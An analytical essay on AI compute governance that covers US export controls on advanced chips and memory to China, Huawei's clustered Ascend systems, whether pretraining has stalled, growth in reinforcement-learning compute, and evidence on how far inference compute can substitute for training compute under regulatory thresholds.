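In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* limited memory for the first time. It used a new measure, memory bandwidth density, which is a memory stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The rule required a licence above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and every stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) then in production exceeded that. The limit applied only to HBM sold separately, so it hindered Chinese firms that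 wanted to build their own AI chips but did not affect HBM already packaged with a processor, as in Nvidia's H20.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went beyond limits on single chips with the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the rule as a worldwide tiered licensing system. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it concerned "large clusters" of advanced chips and the most advanced AI models. The rule allocated many countries a total of 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

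A companion rule required chip manufacturers to presume that any advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a controlled AI chip, unless it met an exception such as having fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, officials scheduled that number to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, a rare case of a threshold that allows for future progress.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The published rule did not limit either speed. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly in unsold stock, and designed another product, the RTX 6000D. Its memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the reported April limit of 1,400.

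By August the U.S. government had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, and in September they reportedly told large firms to stop ordering the RTX 6000D too.

### Huawei's answer: more chips

Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, cannot manufacture processors as good as Nvidia's, so it connects more of them. Its Ascend 910C has two dies in one package and runs at about 780 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, roughly a third of the speed of each processor in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. In April 2025 Huawei presented the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 of these chips across 16 cabinets with thousands of optical links.

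| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 | 384 |
| Speed at 16 bits (thousand trillion FLOP/s) | 180 | 300 |
| Total memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | 576 | 1,229 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 145 | 559 |

Huawei's system performed about 1.7 times as much arithmetic and had over twice the memory bandwidth, but used almost four times the power. For the same arithmetic, it needed about 2.3 times as much electricity. At 8 US cents a kilowatt-hour, that extra electricity costs roughly $220,000 a year, which is small compared with the system's reported price of about $8 million, and China has plenty of electricity.

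Chips are harder to replace. The CloudMatrix contains 768 processor dies, while Nvidia would need about 240 to match its arithmetic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, they would match the peak arithmetic of about 158,000 H100s, while Nvidia was selling millions of processors a year. Joining weaker chips let Huawei build a system that could compete with Nvidia's best, but China still had less computing power than it could have bought without the controls.

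### The rules in force in December 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, in return for a 25% fee, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Sellers still need a licence for China, but officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them, for chips with "a TPP less than 21,000" and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is a computer's working memory, and HBM is one form of it.

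Officials evidently set the limits to fit particular products. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, is only just inside the TPP limit, while Nvidia's B200, at about 40,000 and 8,000, is far outside. In the 1990s officials raised the limit on computers mostly because they could no longer control the machines below it, whereas in 2026 they could still control the H200 and chose to allow its sale.

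The conditions go beyond performance. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Military users may not access the chips, even remotely. For any given chip, the total TPP a company ships to China may not exceed half the total it has shipped to US customers. This limit moves with the American market, so it cannot go out of date as a fixed number can.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also had to decide what counts as part of a chip. In 2006 it had found that formulas with memory or link speeds raised problems of definition. The 2026 rule defines both. Total DRAM bandwidth includes every connection to memory, wherever that memory is, unless the applicant has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed of the chip's connections to the outside, excluding connections between chips in the same package. Applicants have to report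 interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, but the rule sets no limit on any of the three.

The latest change, in November 2026, concerns rented computing power. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a third country that would have needed a licence to be shipped to China. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping.

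As Morrison Foerster explains, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network are counted together. The rule that added this requirement also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the main changes the firm lists do not alter the chip limits of October 2023.

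| What officials measure | Number | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One data-centre chip | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with density of 5.92 | Licence needed for China and many other countries |
| One chip for a buyer in China | TPP below 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes/s | Case-by-case review |
| One separate HBM stack | Over 2 gigabytes/s per square millimetre | Licence needed |
| Data centre or linked group | Over 12,000,000 TPP for customers from embargoed countries | Licence needed |

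Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of every chip, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints the regulations. The threshold equals about 758 H100s. Together they could perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold for training compute, in about five months at peak speed, or in over a year at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A limit on the whole facility handles large numbers of weaker chips better than a limit on each chip, provided that each chip is itself controlled. But the sum still includes only arithmetic, so a data centre full of H200s counts the same as one full of H100s, although H200s can read their memory about 43% faster.

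### What each side says the controls achieved

American officials have mostly pointed to the shortage of chips in China, as Kessler did with his figure for Huawei. Some Chinese evidence supports them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that his company's chips were a generation behind American ones, but that clusters could make up for weak single chips and produce practical results.

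Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years and that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own products. A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's similar warning in comments on the 2022 rule. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but its lost market share is still a real cost to weigh against any delay the controls cause.

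The Trump administration partly accepted this argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) quoted Kessler as saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quoted the President on jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers. But *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, believed China was rejecting the chip.

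It is hard to say how much of China's progress in chips the controls caused. Huawei introduced its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the AI chip rules, and the Chinese government was already spending heavily on the industry. The controls probably gave Chinese AI companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, but they also made it harder for Huawei to get the memory and manufacturing equipment it needed to supply them.

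## Has pretraining stalled, and where has the effort gone?

American officials aimed their chip limits at training, and until late 2024 that mostly meant pretraining. After press reports of modest gains from bigger pretraining runs, some well-known researchers predicted that the method would soon stop producing worthwhile gains. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that if they were right, laws built around pretraining would lose their effect while AI kept advancing by other means.

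People who say that pretraining has stalled may mean that usable human text is running out, that extra compute improves models less than it used to, or that the largest runs have stopped growing. Any one of these can be true without the others.

### The supply of text

Caputo cites an estimate that the world's text comes to about 300 trillion tokens, and adds that leading models seemed to train on about 15 trillion. How soon developers use up the rest depends on how much text a larger run needs, and scaling laws give an answer. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes them as power laws: as developers increase model size, data and compute, loss falls along a line that looks straight on a chart with logarithmic axes. A common form is

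L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find A, B, α and β by experiment. A bigger model shrinks the middle term and more text shrinks the last one. Neither can reduce E, which reflects how unpredictable text is in itself.

Developers increase parameters and training tokens together, because if they increase only one, the other soon accounts for most of the error they could still remove. The best-known recipe, called Chinchilla after a 2022 model, uses 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, which under this recipe equals 0.3 × D², so ten times the compute calls for only about 3.2 times the text. By this rule, 15 trillion tokens suit a run of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and 300 trillion suit one of about 2.7 × 10^28, which is 400 times larger. If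 pretraining compute grew fivefold a year from early 2025, developers would reach the larger run in a little under four years, around the end of 2028.

Other estimates of when training text will run out give similar dates. Epoch AI's study of data stocks, as Longterm Wiki summarises it, put the date between 2026 and 2032. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, suggests that the largest models of 2026 have enough text but that a model of 2028 would need 4.5 times as much as is available.

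Some tokens aren't worth training on, which brings the limit closer, but developers can also get more from the text they have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, and tested the results on fairly easy questions. Better datasets cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold, so the ratio between the two gains may be different for large models.

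Compute can also replace some of the missing text. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on a fixed dataset. With older recipes, adding compute eventually made the models worse because they memorised the text. The loss kept falling when the researchers penalised large parameter values more heavily and averaged the predictions of several models. For a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla recipe recommends at most 250 billion parameters, while the new formula recommends nearly 7,000 times as many at 10^29 FLOP. That is a long extrapolation from small experiments, and nobody has trained such a model. Still, it suggests that a shortage of text would make pretraining require more and more compute before stopping it. Developers can also train on text written by models.

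### Returns on extra compute

Scaling laws predict diminishing returns. Under a power law, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute than the last, and this was already true when pretraining was going well. A stall would mean returns are falling faster than the law predicts.

People who thought pretraining had stalled often pointed to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after a very large pretraining run. Many users found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. But the two models differed in post-training, so the comparison is weak evidence about pretraining. Outsiders also don't know exactly how much compute GPT-4.5 used. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while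 the $200 million cost that Epoch AI used in a later article would have paid for roughly 10^26. Epoch AI had to infer the compute of several closed models from their benchmark scores, and those estimates can't be used to test whether more compute still brings the usual improvement.

Better evidence came out in late 2026. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with the same curve for Anthropic, which he co-founded. Loss falls over time in both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, based his conclusion on OpenAI's results on held-out code, which the company had kept out of the training data. The measure is perplexity, another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is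 on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. As Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so improvements in post-training cannot account for the decline.

These curves plot loss against time, so they combine the effects of larger runs, better data and better methods. They show that pretraining progress has not halted, but not how much an extra operation reduces loss. Magic, a small AI company, plots loss against compute in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) for four models it trained with one recipe. The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

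| Training compute (FLOP) | Code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| 10^22 | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| 10^23 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| 10^24 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

Every tenfold increase reduced the loss on all three kinds of text, but the last increase brought only about half the percentage improvement of the one before. The loss may be approaching its floor, or Magic may not have fully tuned its recipe for the larger size. The largest of these runs is about a thousand times smaller than the largest runs of 2026. Meanwhile, better recipes keep reducing the loss at every size. Magic reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, with about 50 times fewer operations.

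### The size of the largest runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, traces the fivefold annual growth in training compute back to 2020. For a while, though, the best models did not use the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have given about 56 times.

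GPT-5 was the clearest case of effort moving from pretraining to post-training. Each earlier generation had used around a hundred times the compute of the one before. Continuing that pattern would have meant about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, according to the publication Transformer. OpenAI instead put a lot of post-training into a smaller model and released it in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks competition left the company too little time to do the same with one as big as GPT-4.5. The compute figures above cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total than GPT-4.5 did.

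Larger training runs returned in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reported a new base model in April, after 14 months in which OpenAI had improved its products without one. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch AI had predicted a year earlier that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, although serving customers takes up part of it.

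Estimates for the newest models are rough. A summary on Epoch AI's website still lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10^27 each for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It assumes 300 megawatts of chips, enough for about 4 × 10^20 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, running for three months at 40% of peak speed. The same method gives about 1.6 × 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra if its 100,000 chips were Nvidia B200s and also ran for three months. OpenAI might have used different chips or trained for longer, but the estimate would have to be more than 100 times too high for Astra to fall below 10^25.

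Growth in training compute may slow soon for a different reason. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates a limit of about nine months, which developers would reach around 2027. Annual growth would then fall from fivefold to about threefold, unless companies added chips faster.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

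While pretraining runs stayed modest, developers put their effort into reinforcement learning. They start with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or code with tests. The model writes out several attempts at each problem, step by step. A checking program, or a separate reward model trained to judge answers, scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps that led to correct answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with new attempts.

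The compute used in this stage varies enormously. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that DeepSeek's R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and costing about $1 million. That was a fifth of what DeepSeek had used to pretrain the underlying model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through only 90 cycles, each with 8 attempts at each of 64 problems. At about 10,000 tokens an attempt, that makes 460 million tokens and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of its pretraining compute. Microsoft needed so little partly because it had already trained the model on worked solutions, many of them written by stronger models.

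Small amounts of this training brought large gains at first. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, rose from 10% to 71% on a hard school mathematics competition. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind concluded that units of compute are unequal, and that adding them into one total, as American and European rules have done, hides this. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model. At its highest effort setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems of a mathematics test called MATH, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%.

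The writers think o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. If GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, a regulator adding the two would count at most 4.2 × 10^25. The writers argue that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores, which is consistent with the scaling laws. In Magic's results, a tenfold increase in compute cut loss by 4–16%, so a 10% increase would cut it by less than 1%.

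These compute figures are best guesses, and it isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. Part of the gain also comes from extra inference compute, because o1 writes much longer reasoning before it answers. Even so, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also treats o1 as mainly an advance in method rather than the result of much more training compute. GPQA Diamond no longer shows such differences well, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 96% and several competing models are within a few points of that.

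The paper adds that the usual totals exclude the compute used to build reward models, which may involve generating millions of answers.

### How long the growth could last

OpenAI's o3 followed o1 by four months and was trained with ten times as much reasoning compute. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated in 2025 that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The table starts from that ratio and shows how much each tenfold increase in post-training compute adds to the total if pretraining stays at 100 units.

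| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning costs almost nothing, but the third takes more than five times the previous total, and a company can't do that every few months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI expected reasoning compute to catch up with the largest training runs by about 2026 and then grow no faster than training compute as a whole. It also listed obstacles that money alone might not solve. Developers need many varied problems with checkable answers, and nobody knew how well the skills would carry over to subjects such as writing, where a program can't check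 the result.

The tenfold growth must have ended by now. Suppose reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pretraining in September 2024 and grew tenfold every five months, the slower of the estimated rates. Two years later it would have used about 600 times as much as pretraining. Even if pretraining used only 10^25 FLOP, reinforcement learning would have used 6 × 10^27, several times the rough estimate for the whole of GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't tell exactly when growth slowed, or whether reinforcement learning ever overtook pretraining. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study of compute thresholds for the European Commission's research service, noted that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared details of its training methods or compute.

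OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which fits a return to growth in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Capability rose quickly throughout. Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Because those models still improved, pretraining and older kinds of post-training had not stopped working.

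### What kind of change it was

The evidence fits a change in the relative returns to pretraining and reinforcement learning better than a stall. For a year or two, a given amount of compute improved a model far more when used for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so companies short of chips and time used more of it for reinforcement learning. Growth in the training compute of the best models slowed as a result, but the slowdown seems to have ended in 2026. The supply of text may still start to limit pretraining around 2028. The argument that pretraining had already stalled was reasonable in early 2025, when Caputo noted that researchers disagreed about it, but it is much weaker now.

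If pretraining had stalled, the strongest models would have ended up at about the same training compute, and that measure would have become less useful to regulators each year. After a slowdown, officials could keep the threshold and raise it less often. A change in relative returns causes a different error, because a model trained with the same number of operations is now more capable than it would have been when legislators chose the threshold.

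Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new methods performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and the older methods. At the price DeepSeek paid for V3's pretraining, roughly $6 million for 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the expensive model takes about 10^26 FLOP in total and the cheaper one about 1.1 × 10^25. Both exceed the European threshold, but the cheaper one barely does, and a slightly weaker model would fall outside the automatic presumption of systemic risk.

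That gain remains after reinforcement learning stops growing so fast, because smaller developers can keep using the methods. The error probably shrinks for the largest companies, which now apply the same methods to bigger runs and use enough compute on reinforcement learning for it to show up in the total. So the old threshold is most likely to miss models somewhat below it, while the strongest models remain far above it.

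A regulator could try to correct the total by weighting reinforcement learning operations more heavily than pretraining operations. The right weight would probably have been much higher in 2024 than in 2026, and researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind note that it may also depend on the quality of the pretrained model and the reward model. Erben and colleagues said they would probably have made different recommendations if they had written their study a year earlier.

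## How far can inference compute replace training compute?

A rule based on total training compute still counts reinforcement learning, though poorly, but leaves out inference after release. How much this omission weakens the rule depends on how far extra inference can replace training and how much that inference costs.

### Ways to use more inference

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that a model uses about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to write one token. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 2 × 10^15 FLOP for a 10,000-token answer.

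Many of those tokens may be reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Such reasoning did little for early language models. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, credits reinforcement learning with making models benefit more from extra inference. A developer who wants to use much more inference therefore also needs some of this newer training.

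A user can also generate many answers and keep the best. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

which comes to 64% for 20 attempts and over 99% for 100. To benefit, the user needs some way to pick out the right answer. A program can test code or check a formal proof, but nobody can cheaply check 100 business plans. Where no checker exists, users can take the most common answer or ask a model to choose, and both methods make mistakes. Some combine the answers instead. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that repeatedly merges a model's own attempts, which brought a Chinese model with 4 billion parameters level with o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model.

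The formula is too optimistic for a set of problems that vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of half the problems on any attempt, and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, but with 100 attempts per problem it solves only about 50% of the problems, and a million attempts would not raise that. Roberts and colleagues avoid this error by estimating how success rates vary across problems.

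Search uses compute more efficiently than independent attempts because it drops weak lines early and puts more compute into promising ones. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, calls its neural network thousands of times to look ahead before each move. Ord's GovAI report gives its playing strength as 5,185 on the Elo scale with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. A 400-point gap on that scale makes the stronger player a ten-to-one favorite, so search turned a professional-level player into one that no human could realistically beat. Go suits search unusually well because a computer can simulate every possible move exactly.

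Long agent runs use the most inference. An agent is a model that works in many steps with tools such as a command line, reading the result of each step before taking the next. A single run can reach 100 million tokens, or up to 2 × 10^19 FLOP on the 100-billion-parameter model. Much of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold, the software around the model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* surveyed tools, prompts, scaffolds and ways of choosing among answers. On relevant tests, each typically improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 30 times more pretraining compute.

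### An L-shaped curve

An iso-capability curve shows the combinations of training compute and inference compute per task that reach the same score. With training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, both on log scales, the curve looks like an L with a rounded corner. Only in the corner can one kind of compute be traded for the other, and there the curve slopes down to the right as more training makes up for less inference. To the left, the curve is almost vertical because a model with too little training cannot reach the score however long it runs. To the right, it flattens because even a very well-trained model needs some minimum of inference to write an answer.

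In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated the size of the tradeoff between training and inference compute. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of training compute in exchange for somewhat more than one of inference compute, or the reverse. Later writers usually quote this as one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their limits for each technique, and the table converts these limits into factors.

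| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16× | 5× |
| Tree search, as in AlphaGo Zero | 40× | 40× |
| Removing parameters from a trained model | about 10× | about 10× |
| Many samples, costly to check | 10× | 28× |
| Many samples, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

The figures in the last row are far larger than the others because a weak model can try a million times when a program can recognise a correct answer using almost no compute. Villalobos and Atkinson thought few economically important tasks would allow this. They gave no figure for chains of reasoning and wrote before reasoning models existed, so inference compute may be able to replace more training compute in newer models.

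Ord's best-known example, in the GovAI report, involves a much larger trade than usual. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference. That trades four orders of magnitude of inference for three of training, a rate within the usual range. But three orders is about the most training compute that Villalobos and Atkinson thought inference could replace on easily checked tasks, and at their rate it would take a million times more inference. Ord accepts that current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of compute can raise. He also notes that developers keep raising it, and that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

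Developers can also train a model with its later use in mind. Roberts and colleagues fitted a formula for doing this to 106 small models, the largest with 901 million parameters. They then compared models with the same training compute and the same inference budget, which let smaller models make more attempts. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the best model of the size that the Chinchilla recipe favours had 455 million parameters, made about two attempts and succeeded 27% of the time. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 12 times as much text, made 27 attempts and succeeded 50% of the time.

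The smaller model scored higher on all eight tests, although both models scored close to zero on several. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a checker that always identifies a correct answer. The experiments are also tiny by commercial standards. Still, they show that two models with equal training compute can differ substantially in how much they gain from inference compute, even though both fall on the same side of any training compute threshold.

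### What public test scores show

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe, has proposed an international agreement to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in its governance programme, examined whether extra inference could make such a limit ineffective. He took published scores on four tests of science, mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents, and grouped them by the number of tokens the model wrote and its estimated training compute. He then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

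Models with more training compute scored higher at every level of token use, and scores levelled off as tokens increased. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders, close to the Villalobos and Atkinson estimate, but that would be a factor of 25.

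A smaller model also uses fewer operations per token. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, so each token takes about a third of the operations. Generating fourteen times the tokens then takes only about 4.5 times the operations. If the two models were closer in size, the factor could be 10 or more. On this evidence, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took less extra inference compute than the usual estimate of 10 to 100 times.

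That result is one score on one test. Each group covers a threefold range of training compute, and outsiders had to estimate the compute of most closed models. The groups also mix models of different ages, so some of the apparent effect of training compute may come from better methods.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b give a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day, and the larger model took nine times as much compute to train. Both use a fraction of their parameters for each token, 3.6 billion in the smaller and 5.1 billion in the larger, so a token takes only about 30% less compute on the smaller model. The larger model scored higher on every test at every amount of inference.

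Ruiloba Portilla then measured how much each model's score rose between low and high reasoning effort, for the same proportional increase in tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller gained more. Across the whole set of tests, the larger model tended to gain more than the smaller on the harder ones.

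So extra inference helps a smaller model catch up mainly on easier tasks. Ruiloba Portilla says this in his summary, but in his policy discussion he concludes the opposite, that inference replaces training best on harder and longer tasks. His data support the summary. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also supports it with a theoretical model of the choice between more training data and more sampled answers. Given a good judge to pick the best answer, extra samples are the better use of compute on easy tasks, and their advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. Part of the gpt-oss pattern, though, may arise simply because the larger model already scores near the maximum on easy tests and has little left to gain.

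This is fairly reassuring for a regulator worried about the hardest and most dangerous tasks, because those are the tasks on which a model with little training should be least able to catch up. But the evidence comes from single runs on tests with clear answers. Ruiloba Portilla points out that it leaves out repeated sampling, the technique with the longest span in the 2023 estimates.

### Larger budgets at the UK AI Security Institute

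The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied repeated attempts and long agent runs directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study covered seven tests and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of the models took the five main tests, and an overlapping group had taken the two cybersecurity tests earlier. On the main tests, the researchers ran every task both with and without telling the model whether its answers were correct. Each model tried each task five times in each condition and could keep submitting answers until it solved the task, began repeating itself or ran out of tokens.

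The stated token budgets of 10 to 1,000 times the published norm apply to three of the main tests. On the two software tests, the new limits were only 1.4 and 1.9 times higher than what some evaluators already allow. The gains in the table are measured from the upper end of the usual range and averaged over models.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
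| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software rows show small gains because the researchers added little inference compute. TerminalBench scores were still rising for all six models at the compute limit. The HealthBench result is much stronger evidence that extra inference compute adds little there, since 625 times more tokens barely raised scores. The mathematics gain is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems, so each is worth more than 8 points, and because results varied widely between models.

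The cybersecurity tests had limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens. All ten models that tried a set of 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at the limit. So were three of the five models that attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The other two were the oldest model, which appeared to have reached the end of its ability, and the newest, which levelled off after completing most of the steps.

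These curves usually plot compute on a horizontal axis that rises in factors of ten. Ord warns in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that such an axis makes the gains look better than they are. A straight upward line means that each equal improvement multiplies the compute needed by the same factor.

The newer models gained more from large budgets. They solved tasks that older models never solved, and they were also more reliable on most tests. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. This fits Ruiloba Portilla's results, in which newer models also tended to plateau later.

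Newer models make better use of inference compute, and what this means for training thresholds depends on the cause. If the cause is more training compute, inference adds to training and the most heavily trained models keep their lead. If the cause is better methods, a developer with a modest training budget can adopt them and also gain from long inference runs. McFadyen and colleagues sorted the models by release date, not training compute, so their results cannot separate the two causes. But GPT-5, one of the models they tested, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests that better methods account for some of the improvement.

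The study also shows that repeated submissions help more when answers can be checked. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added about 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. On most tests the model gained something even without this feedback, partly because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, whereas a user with no answer key would have to guess which one to trust.

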